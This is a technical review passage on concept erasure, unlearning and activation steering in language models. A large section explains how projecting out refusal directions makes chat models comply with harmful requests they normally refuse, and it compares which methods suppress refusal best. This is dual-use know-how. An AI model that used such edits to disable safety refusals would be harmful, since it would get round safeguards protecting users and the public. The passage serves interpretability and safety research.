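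They erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two language models. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about each concept and asked multiple-choice questions with four options. Such relearning tests measure how easily knowledge comes back. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after relearning for two existing methods, RMU and CRISP:

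| Method | Gemma-2-2B, original method | Gemma-2-2B, with EMBER | Llama-3.1-8B, original method | Llama-3.1-8B, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56 | 47 | 70 | 47 |
| CRISP | 55 | 42 | 76 | 52 |

Relearning restored most of the knowledge when RMU or CRISP was used alone, judging by the unedited Llama model's accuracy of 84%. Combining EMBER with a third method, which removes directions from the MLP weights, kept Llama's accuracy after relearning to 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

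Suslik and colleagues conclude that the embeddings store knowledge of the concept, but an embedding could also work like an index entry that later layers use to look up facts. After EMBER, Gemma's response to a question about the main character in Harry Potter was a request for context, as if the name were unfamiliar. Damage to either the stored knowledge or the index would make relearning harder. Random noise of matching size in the same embeddings had much less effect than EMBER, so the direction of the edit matters. Relearning scores can also reflect newly taught facts if the training paragraphs contain the answers.

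### Cases that the fitting data did not cover

LEACE equalises the class means over the whole data set used to fit it, but the means can still differ within parts of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a probe that fails across all biographies but succeeds on those of nurses. Work by He and colleagues shows that when a task and an attribute are associated, erasing the attribute overall can create differences within each group.

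One experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, with or without a tube. The score then averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one, and LEACE has to remove this gap of 0.77. If the score still separates the two diagnoses by one point afterwards, then among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must average 0.77 lower than those without one. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to detect the tube.

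He et al. prove that if the task and the attribute are associated, no edit that preserves any linear signal for the task can make the attribute's class means equal both overall and within each diagnosis. This matters in practice when the mix of cases changes. For example, if a hospital fitted LEACE on all its X-rays and later shared only those with collapsed lungs, a linear probe could detect the tubes.

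In the experiments, a probe given only the erased X-ray embeddings was worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The embeddings might therefore have passed a standard audit, even though tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. This kind of leakage also persisted in all four image models when He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces.

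Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes up to two directions to equalise the means within each diagnosis, but keeps the overall difference that the diagnosis explains. It recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the main task. But on new patients, the leakage within diagnoses stayed close to LEACE's, so the practical benefit was mainly better accuracy.

An edit can also suppress knowledge in open-ended answers but leave some of it available in multiple-choice ones. After CRISP, Gemma's accuracy on open-ended questions about the erased concepts fell from 52% to 2%, but it still got 33% of multiple-choice questions right, somewhat above guessing. The gap was wider for Llama after the method that edits MLP weights directly, with 11% on open-ended questions and 44% on multiple choice. Suslik and colleagues also warn that erasing a concept from English tokens would not suppress it in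 another language, because they drew their edits from English Wikipedia.

### Traces that the edit adds

Some edits put information about the label into the activations. EleutherAI derived a version of LEACE for cases in which the researcher knows every example's label when applying the edit. For a concept with two values, Oracle LEACE is

x′ = x + (p − z) δ

where z is the label (1 or 0), p is the share of examples with label 1, and δ is the difference in means. With equally common classes, it moves each class half of the difference towards the other. This is the smallest change that makes the class means equal, and it can be smaller than ordinary LEACE's because it can treat the two classes differently.

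Treating the classes differently can reveal the label. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, which is always 0 or 1. It is 1 for 75% of class A and for 25% of class B, so the best possible probe is right 75% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.25 from every example in class A and adds 0.25 to every example in class B. Both means are now 0.5, so a linear probe trained in the standard way gets a weight of zero and does no better than chance. But the values in class A are now −0.25 and 0.75, while those in class B are 0.25 and 1.25, so a nonlinear probe can identify the class every time.

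EleutherAI saw a similar effect in preliminary experiments. Neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such data. A frozen model should be safer, because its weights cannot adapt to the label information that the edit adds. Ordinary LEACE cannot add such information, because it applies the same function to every activation without using the label.

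Equalising the covariances of the classes can cause the same problem. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) discusses a quadratic version of LEACE that transforms each class differently to remove differences in both mean and covariance. Image pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so the original images all fit inside one box. After the edit, each class fits inside a box of a different shape, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to identify the classes by these shapes. To avoid this, the paper applies the same transformation to every example, which removes only some of the quadratic information but cannot add information about the label.

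### Recoverable information and returning behaviour

A probe's success after an edit and the return of a behaviour are different outcomes, and either can occur without the other. Jiang's parity results include an example of each. Besides training new probes, Jiang removed the subspaces found by INLP from the running models, and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. The loss in the table is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappeared, and all figures are averages over four runs:

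| Architecture | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (%) | Loss after INLP (%) | Loss after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 65.6 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Mamba | 72 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | 100 | 85.9 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| GRU | 100 | 64.6 | 77.9 | 2.4 |

The larger removals indicate that these models use the information, even though removing a single probe direction had reduced their advantage on parity and permutations by at most 5%. The single-direction result alone could therefore have been misleading. However, the random subspaces are an imperfect control, because INLP picks directions related to the label, and these may also carry other information that the output depends on.

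In the LSTM, a new probe still identified parity 86% of the time, but the model had lost nearly all its ability to output it. The information remained in a form that the output layer could not use. In one of the four Mamba runs, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4%, about the same as guessing, yet the model performed as well as before. The directions were removed at the last of the four layers, so no later block could have rebuilt the answer. Presumably the answer remained in a nonlinear form that the final processing could use, or in a linear signal too weak for the probe to detect. Results varied widely between runs, and Jiang doesn't treat this case as a property of Mamba.

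Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 coordinates. On parity, removing up to 256 directions reduced Pythia's advantage by 71% and Mamba's by 89%, while removing random subspaces reduced it by 1% to 2%. Across parity and brackets, a new probe fell to chance accuracy before the 256-direction limit in only 4 of 16 runs.

A behaviour can also continue because the model used the information before the point where it was erased. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that a visual cue can still affect a decision after linear probes can barely detect it. Later computation may already have incorporated the cue's effect. For example, if an early layer has used a person's gender to predict their profession, erasing gender at a later layer leaves that prediction in place.

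A model can also stop producing an output while keeping the information behind it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* using a small autoencoder, a network that compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. Two of the features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis, so removing B's direction with LEACE also removed A's and roughly doubled the error in reconstructing A. The researchers instead trained the network to keep its output for B near zero, without changing the part that compresses the features.

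After this training, the output for B had an average AUC of 0.505 across 100 such networks, no better than guessing. The training had pushed the score for B below the threshold at which the output unit responds. Restoring one number, the unit's bias, to its earlier value raised the AUC to 0.815. The networks then detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, with false alarms on about 1% of the others. This recovery needs a saved copy of the old bias, so it isn't a general way to attack an edited model.

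When Samanta and colleagues replaced the silent score with its absolute value, the output grew but responded more strongly to A than to B, and the AUC fell to 0.159. A test that checked only whether the model had started reporting B again would have counted this as a recovery.

The result changed when training could also alter the compression. In 30 networks, restoring the bias then gave an AUC of only 0.501, and a linear probe on the compressed numbers reached 0.511. Further tests showed that B interfered with the reconstruction of the other 15 outputs, so training those outputs shrank B's contribution even without a penalty on B's own output. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected B with an AUC of 0.722, but adding noise equal to 10% of the original size of the compressed activations reduced this to 0.502.

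## How many directions control refusal

Researchers have tested the three answers most directly on refusal, where a chat model declines a request. Refusals are easy to count, so researchers can edit the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, without relying on a probe. In some experiments a single direction controls refusal, in others every direction in a five-dimensional region does, and in others five directions together are too few. The results differ mostly because the experiments counted different things and included different refusals.

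### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Projecting this direction out made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one steered model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

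The result from Arditi and colleagues is good evidence that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but it doesn't show that only one direction works. They computed many candidate directions from different places in each model and kept the one that performed best on a validation set.

How well removing the direction worked also depended on the rest of the prompt. On a second benchmark, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of harmful requests given alone, but only 23% when they followed the model's usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 63% and 4%. The system prompt made much less difference to the Qwen models. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that their content doesn't fully explain the gap.

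### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to find refusal directions by their effects, instead of computing them from class means. The method optimizes a direction so that adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out stops the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

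A single direction found this way suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, with smaller side effects. Projecting out either direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but the new direction lowered them 40% less on average.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. The regions are cones, which consist of all the combinations

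r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions of length one and at least one λᵢ is positive. A subspace also allows negative multiples. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the subspace is the whole sheet of paper and the cone is its upper right quarter. The direction (1, −1) belongs to the subspace but not to the cone. It combines a push towards refusal with a push away from it, so the two could cancel.

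All the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. Each cone was checked by drawing 256 directions from it and projecting out each one separately. Projecting out the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported cones of more dimensions than smaller ones.

Each of these tests removed only one direction. A five-dimensional cone therefore means that removing any one of many different directions works, not that five have to be removed.

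A cone can appear even when the model bases its refusals on a single number. Suppose that a harmful request produces the activation (4, 4), and that the model refuses if the sum of the two coordinates is above 5. The sum is 8, so the model refuses. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), with a sum of 4, and the model complies. Projecting out the second coordinate, or any direction between the two axes, lowers the sum by at least as much. Every direction in the upper right quadrant therefore suppresses refusal when projected out, and together these directions form a two-dimensional cone.

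The dimension of the cone in this example depends on the threshold. With more coordinates, one can pick d perpendicular directions that each carry an equal share of the sum, so removing one lowers it by 8/d. With a threshold of 5, three directions are too many, because removing one leaves 5.33, which is still above the threshold. With a threshold of 6.5, five directions work, because removing one leaves 6.4. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6.5 therefore increases the cone's dimension from two to five, even though the model still computes only one sum. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows that a cone's dimension can reflect how narrowly a model exceeds its threshold for refusing.

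### Directions that don't disturb each other

Wollschläger and colleagues had another reason to think that several mechanisms control refusal. If two directions are perpendicular, projecting out one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers can still mix them. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and projecting out either one weakened the other in later layers.

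They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions r and v pass if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v removed, r)

and the same holds with r and v swapped. Here x is the activation, and removing v includes its effects on later layers. The cosine measures how strongly the activation points along a direction, so the test requires that removing one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged throughout the model.

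Several directions trained to come close to this standard each suppressed refusal much better than random directions did, although later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed more refusals. Removing four worked better than removing the difference in means, but removing more than four added little. Combining differences in means from several layers gave no improvement.

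Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal, but their results also fit a model that adds up several signals and makes one decision. In the example with the sum, the two coordinates don't affect each other, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing either one. If the activation has enough other coordinates that removing one hardly changes the activation's length, the pair nearly passes the test of independence. The researchers note that they trained all their directions on the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

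### Eleven kinds of refusal

All these experiments concern harmful requests, but chat models decline requests for other reasons too. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some concern hate speech, help with crimes or professional advice. In others, the request calls for an ability the model lacks, treats the model as a person or leaves out necessary information. Another kind is the refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful.

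Computing a separate difference in means for each kind of refusal in Gemma 2 9B gave directions that typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, though a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Different samples of the same kind gave directions with a cosine of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and unclear requests.

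*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar contrast in six models. At every layer, activations for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals were less similar to each other than activations for matched control prompts were.

The directions for two kinds of refusal can have a cosine near 0.5 because they share a comparison group, even if the two kinds have nothing else in common. For ten of the 11 kinds, Joad and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from the same pool. If the mean for harmless prompts and the means for two kinds of refusal are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless mean to the other two are then 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of exactly 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that two kinds of refusal are about half the same.

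Steering made the kinds look much more alike. Joad and colleagues added each direction while the models answered 200 requests, half of which called for a refusal. With strong steering, almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything, including the harmless half. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, because steering that increased correct refusals also increased refusals of harmless requests.

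At full strength, all directions that make a model refuse everything look the same, so weaker settings are more informative. At one intermediate strength in Gemma, steering along each of the 11 directions made the model refuse 91% to 99% of the requests that called for refusal, but also 38% to 82% of harmless requests. Some of this range arises because the same amount of steering has more effect along some directions than others, but the trade-off between correct and unnecessary refusals is still only roughly the same for all of them. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception, as it made the model refuse about 50% of both kinds of request.

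The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. Steering Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it attribute every refusal to what an AI can't do. The direction for incomplete requests usually made it reply that it didn't understand. The pattern was weaker in Llama, which gave safety as its most common reason with nine of the 11 directions.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features to look for what different kinds of refusal share in Gemma. For each of 11 kinds, they listed the 1,000 most associated features. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This suggests that the kinds share a large set of features, with a smaller number added for each kind, though the shared pool of harmless prompts probably increases the overlap here too.

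Removing directions revealed differences that steering had not. Projecting out the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear, exceeded their abilities or treated them as people. In another test covering all 11 kinds, no direction from a single kind reversed more than 15% of Gemma's refusals. One direction estimated from a mixture of all the kinds reversed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

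The two tests are hard to reconcile in detail because the safety direction reversed only 2% of Gemma's refusals in the second test, even though about two thirds of those refusals concerned safety or content policy. Still, the broader pattern is that one direction could reverse most refusals of every kind, but only when the data used to estimate it covered every kind.

Joad and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the usual direction represents refusal in general. In most data sets, the requests a model refuses are also the harmful ones, so the difference in means combines harm with refusal. To separate the two, the researchers compared harmless requests that Gemma wrongly refused with ones it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the usual one. The two should have been much closer if the usual direction represented only that the model was about to refuse.

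### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, proposed a definition for the number of directions needed to control a behaviour. They score an edit by the share of responses that show the intended change and are still coherent. Let S(k) be the score with a subspace of k directions. The steering dimensionality is t if more directions help up to t and add little after that:

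S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Both conditions must hold when directions are added to induce the behaviour and when they are projected out to suppress it. For example, if one, two, three and five directions scored 50%, 70%, 90% and 90%, the answer would be three. If every subspace scored 5%, the formulas alone would give an answer of one. Wang and colleagues therefore require t directions to control the behaviour reliably, although they set no minimum score.

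They applied the definition to two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In safety refusal, the model refuses harmful requests. In what they call refusal in general contexts, the model is instructed to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. For each kind, they used 200 contrast pairs to estimate subspaces of one, two, three and five directions. They did this with PCA, singular value decomposition, and K-means clustering, which groups the pair differences and uses each group's average.

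Safety refusal was one-dimensional. A single direction induced it almost as well as five, and projecting out one direction was enough to suppress it on harmful requests. In Qwen, all three estimation methods found directions that worked, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that many different directions work. In Llama, only PCA failed to find a working direction. PCA subtracts the average difference between pairs before it looks for directions, and when one direction controls a behaviour, that average may be the direction needed.

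Even five directions were not enough to control instructed refusal in either model. In Llama, adding directions induced refusal, with little improvement beyond three, but projecting them out had almost no effect. In Qwen, projecting them out changed the refusals but made many responses incoherent. Removing the subspace for safety refusal did little to stop instructed refusal in either model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that instructed refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. That is possible, but their experiment also changed how the contrast pairs were built. The pairs for safety refusal were harmful and harmless requests, while those for instructed refusal were refusing and helpful replies to the same request. The second method may capture features of the written refusal and miss what caused the model to refuse. The failure of five directions therefore doesn't show that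 six or more would work, or that any linear subspace would.

The two behaviours may also differ more than their wording suggests. A model instructed not to explain nuclear fusion is obeying when it declines. An edit that stops it from declining might have to interfere with instruction-following in general, which would help explain why Qwen's responses became incoherent.

Even for safety refusal, the evidence for a single direction is mixed. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing five directions suppressed refusal clearly more than removing one in each of two Qwen models when the directions were estimated with one method. The gain was smaller with other estimation methods.

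### Difference in means against INLP

INLP gives another way to compare one direction with many. In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) ran it on harmful and harmless requests in five open chat models. They removed the resulting directions with the usual projection and separately tested counterfactual flipping, which uses the same directions to move each activation to the opposite side, so that a harmful request looks like a harmless one.

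Flipping the activations suppressed refusal about as well as projecting out the difference in means. The INLP projection was consistently weaker, even though it removed more directions. It left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the absence of a concept may differ from its opposite in these models.

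Erasing the information that triggers a behaviour can leave the behaviour in place, or even extend it to new cases. Suppose that harmful requests sit at 2 on a single coordinate, harmless ones sit at −2, and the model refuses anything above −1. Projection moves every request to 0. A probe can then no longer use this coordinate to distinguish the two groups, but the model refuses both. Flipping the coordinate's sign instead moves the harmful requests to −2, and the model answers them.

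Removing the difference in means is also a projection, so its better results need a separate explanation. One possibility is that the edit acts partly as steering because, as described earlier, setting the coordinate to zero can move a refused request past the answered group instead of leaving it between the two groups.

Different methods can also find considerably different directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared cases where a model declined to answer with cases where it answered wrongly. The difference in means had a cosine of only 0.46 with the probe's direction. As with the tilted ovals, the probe accounted for covariance and relied less on the directions in which activations varied most.

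Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that using only the leading INLP directions kept most of the suppression and had little effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. So the full INLP count overstates how many directions one needs to control refusal, just as it can overstate how many one needs to erase a concept.

### Which refusals a direction covers

A cone's dimension is the number of directions that can each control refusal alone, while steering dimensionality is the number that must be used together. Refusal of harmful requests can therefore have a five-dimensional cone and a steering dimensionality of one. For the same reason, finding a new refusal direction, even one perpendicular to the old one, doesn't show that the old one was inadequate.

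The measured dimensionality also depends on which kinds of requests the data set covers. Suppose that a model refuses if either of two coordinates is above 5, where the first responds to harm and the second to an instruction to refuse. In a data set of harmful requests without such instructions, projecting out the first coordinate stops every refusal and also projecting out the second changes nothing, so the steering dimensionality is one. It rises to two if the data set also includes instructed refusals. Adding more requests of the first kind would never reveal the second coordinate, because it doesn't affect whether the model refuses them. Llama-2's system prompt and Joad and colleagues' unclear requests may both have exposed parts of refusal that the original data did not cover.

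A direction can also control refusal without representing it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted one direction for refusal and another for a compliant persona in two chat models, and found that the persona controls whether the models refuse. Counting every direction that changes the refusal rate would therefore include directions like the persona one, which don't represent refusal.

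The number of directions may also vary between models. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) measured how alignment training changed activations on safety prompts, beyond its effect on control prompts. Averaged over layers, the main direction of this change had a cosine of 0.86 with the kind of refusal direction Arditi and colleagues used in Gemma 2 9B and 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A single direction therefore summarizes the effect of training better in Gemma and Llama than in Qwen.

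Developers may be able to influence how many directions control refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can weaken attacks that remove a single refusal vector. It can also raise the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of activation differences divided by the squared size along their largest direction. If the squared sizes along three directions are 10, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.2, and if they are 4, 4 and 4, it is 3. The single direction found in 2024 may therefore be partly due to how uniformly developers had trained those models to refuse.

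## Steering other behaviours with one direction or several

Researchers have also tried to improve control over truthfulness, sentiment, toxicity and other behaviours by using more than one direction. Most of the gains they report come from choosing a single direction more carefully. The evidence that control requires several directions at once is much weaker.

### Counting causal dimensions

Successful steering with one vector doesn't show how many directions a model uses for a concept, because the experiment tests only one. *The Confidence Manifold* makes this point about correctness. As the steering strength along a probe's direction rose from −5 to 5, Qwen2-7B's error rate on 617 questions fell from 61% to 52%, while random directions changed it by less than a percentage point. This result could occur whether the model used one direction for correctness or eight.

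Erasure also doesn't show how many dimensions correctness occupies. RLACE reduces detection of correctness to chance by removing one direction, but it could do this for any two-valued concept. INLP lowers detection gradually, with the largest single drop from the first direction it removes, which would fit one dimension as well as several.

The paper therefore relies on distributed alignment search, which swaps part of one activation for the matching part of another. Let x come from a question with a correct answer and y from one with an incorrect answer. The columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length one, and the swap is

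x′ = x + RRᵀ(y − x)

If x = (2, 5), y = (−2, 1) and R holds only the horizontal direction, then x′ = (−2, 5). A training procedure rotates R until such swaps flip the prediction of correctness as reliably as possible. Repeating the search for different values of k shows how many dimensions the swap needs. The paper did this for values from 1 to 32 in five models:

| Model | Best number of dimensions | AUC at the best number | AUC at 32 dimensions |
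|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

The paper counts four of the five models as worse at 32 dimensions, treating Llama's small drop as no real change. It concludes that, at least for these models and layers, the causal effect fits in five or fewer dimensions.

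That is a reasonable upper bound, but it doesn't show that one dimension is too few. The score probably falls at 32 dimensions because there is too little data. A 32-dimensional subspace could contain the best three directions and 29 that don't affect the prediction, so with unlimited data the score should hardly fall. The best number of dimensions in the table may partly reflect how many directions the training examples can support.

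A separate analysis of 11 models found that probes for correctness worked best with two to eight dimensions. The analysis used partial least squares, which starts with the direction that covaries most with the label and then adds others. For a two-valued label, the first direction is the difference in means, and later ones correct for covariance between coordinates. On the tilted ovals, this method needs two directions, (1, 0) and a second that combines with it to give (5, −3), even though the central subspace is a line.

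Correctness might be similar. Within the small subspaces, classifiers that could use differences in covariance did no better than a linear probe, which suggests that the classes differ mainly in their means. But partial least squares would have discarded a direction along which the classes differ only in spread, so the comparison can't rule out such directions.

The number of dimensions found also depends on the data. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored below chance on another data set, HaluEval. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached an AUC of 0.99, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.08 with the old one. For Qwen2-7B, training probes on several data sets together raised the average AUC on held-out data sets from 0.66 to 0.91. Much of what looks like an extra dimension of correctness may therefore come from differences between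 the data sets.

### Spread is hard to steer with a vector

In the round and tall clouds, a probe benefits from the vertical coordinate, but a steering vector doesn't. Adding 2 to that coordinate moves a point from 1 to 3, where the tall cloud is more likely, but it also moves a point from −3 to −1, where the round cloud is more likely. Subtracting 2 has the same problem. Multiplying the vertical coordinate by three would give the round cloud the tall cloud's spread, but that isn't additive steering.

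Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, tried to keep the simplicity of adding a vector while using differences in spread. Their method, HiDRA, multiplies each activation by a random matrix A with thousands of rows. It then applies a function σ that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, for example by half. In this larger space it adds d, the difference in means there, and then reverses the steps:

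x′ = A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ax) + αd)

Here A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, maps back to the original space. The function σ turns a difference in spread into a difference in means. If σ halves negative numbers, the average of σ(x₂) is about 0.2 for the round cloud and 0.6 for the tall one, although x₂ averages zero in both. Pham and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for activations modelled as sums of normally distributed features.

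The proof concerns how well the larger space separates the classes, and it doesn't guarantee that the edit moves activations the right way. Suppose the random matrix has just two rows, which turn x₂ into x₂ and −x₂. A point with x₂ = 3 becomes (3, −1.5) after σ. To make it look more like the tall cloud, HiDRA adds 0.4 to both numbers, giving (3.4, −1.1). Reversing σ gives (3.4, −2.2), and mapping back to the original space gives x₂ = 2.8, so the point has moved towards the centre, which is the wrong way.

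HiDRA may still work for other reasons. Pham and colleagues tested six behaviours in Gemma 2 9B by measuring the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched each behaviour. For sycophancy, the probability was 0.53 without steering. Steering with the difference in means could raise it to 0.72 or lower it to 0.35, while HiDRA could raise it to 0.75 or lower it to 0.27. HiDRA had the larger effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was increasing a preference for immediate reward, where HiDRA reached 0.67 and the difference in means reached 0.82.

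On a truthfulness test of about 40 questions, HiDRA scored 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points higher than a steering method based on means in two models, when both methods steered every token. Each gain amounts to less than one question.

### Cleaning a single vector

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses several directions as a filter. A difference in means can include accidental features of the examples, such as their topic. If the examples of formal writing are mostly about law, adding the difference could make the model's writing more formal but also more likely to be about law.

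Their method compares a target concept with a set of other concepts. For each concept c, it computes a matrix S_c, the average outer product of its activations after subtracting the average of all the concept means. It then takes the top k eigenvectors of

S(target) − r · average of S(others)

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other concepts. The steering vector is the target mean minus the average of all the concept means, projected onto those k directions. If that difference is (1, 2), with the concept on the first axis and topic on the second, keeping only the first axis turns it into (1, 0).

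AxBench scores steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they combine the target concept, fluency and following the instruction. On Gemma 2 9B, the difference in means scored 0.48 and the new method 0.84. Across three models, the new method improved on the difference in means by 75% to 151%. Part of the gain came from measuring the target against the average of many concepts, but filtering alone added 0.28 to 0.36 points to the ordinary difference in means. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better on this benchmark, scoring 1.03 on Gemma.

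Xenos and colleagues also introduced a confounding topic by drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic group. The filter reduced the steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.85 to 0.07, and reduced the drop in its score from 46% to 12%.

This is good evidence that covariance can improve steering, but the method still adds only one vector to the model. Setting k = 32 worked well across tasks, but k is the size of the filter, not the number of directions needed for control.

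### Multiplying by a conceptor

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, multiply the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector. They pool activations from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, and average their outer products to get a matrix R. The conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

With α = 1, C scales directions in which the average squared activation is 9, 1 and 1/9 by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. C is therefore a soft projection, which weakens directions to different degrees instead of keeping or deleting each one. The edit either replaces the activation x with βCx, where β sets the strength, or blends x with βCx.

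In two Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled sentiment activations contained at least 95% of the squared length of the difference in means, while the main directions from either end of the sentiment scale alone contained about 10%. The result was similar for depressive language but weaker for political leaning and in a Qwen model.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that a conceptor can achieve anything that additive steering can, but this doesn't follow, because a subspace can contain the direction from negative to positive sentiment without the conceptor moving activations along it. The conceptor never changes the sign of a component, and its construction treats both ends of that direction alike, so it steers towards sentiment in general rather than towards positive sentiment.

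On 500 prompts, they measured how often steering increased the target concept. For sentiment, conceptors scored 0.68 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.72 in the larger one, while their difference-in-means baseline scored 0.56 in both. For political leaning and depressive language, conceptors led by 0.02 to 0.12. However, the baseline subtracted the mean for random sentences from the mean for both ends of the concept together. The usual method takes the difference between the two ends, so these figures don't measure a gain over it.

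Blending produced degenerate text, such as long repetition, in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for the baseline. Full replacement, which was usually more effective than blending, produced it in 38%.

Conceptors also provide a soft count of dimensions, the sum of the multipliers in C. In the smaller Gemma model, this was 196.4 for sentiment and 197.8 for depressive language. The researchers used 200 sentences for each concept, so neither count could exceed 200. Both counts mostly reflect the sample size, though the researchers suggest that the higher one reflects a more complex concept.

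### Gradients, SIR and SAVE

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, come closest to using sufficient dimension reduction for steering. They train a recursive feature machine, the nonlinear predictor described earlier, on the activations at each layer, which can be done with as few as 64 labelled prompts. They steer with the top eigenvector of the predictor's average gradient outer product, an estimator of the central mean subspace.

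Beaglehole and colleagues steered models towards particular programming languages, scientific subjects and Shakespearean English, including some concepts that earlier contrastive methods had failed to steer. Using the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the nonlinear predictor scored higher than logistic regression on three of four hallucination-detection tests, with 82.0% against 71.0% on one of them, but slightly lower on the fourth, with 91.6% against 92.8%.

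The gradient matrix can have many useful eigenvectors, but the basic steering method adds only one per layer. The eigenvectors also have no sign, because multiplying a gradient by itself discards its sign. A researcher can use the labels to find the right sign for a direction like the horizontal one in the two clouds, but the vertical one has no right sign.

None of these methods computes a steering direction with SAVE. Like SAVE, the contrastive covariance method compares how much classes vary, but it keeps only directions in which the target class varies more than the others. SAVE also keeps directions in which the target class varies less.

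For a two-valued label, SIR finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, which Pham and colleagues tested on refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the discriminant direction had an 89% success rate at suppressing refusal, compared with 94% for adding the difference in means. Projecting out the discriminant direction had a success rate of only 6%, compared with 72% for projecting out the difference in means.

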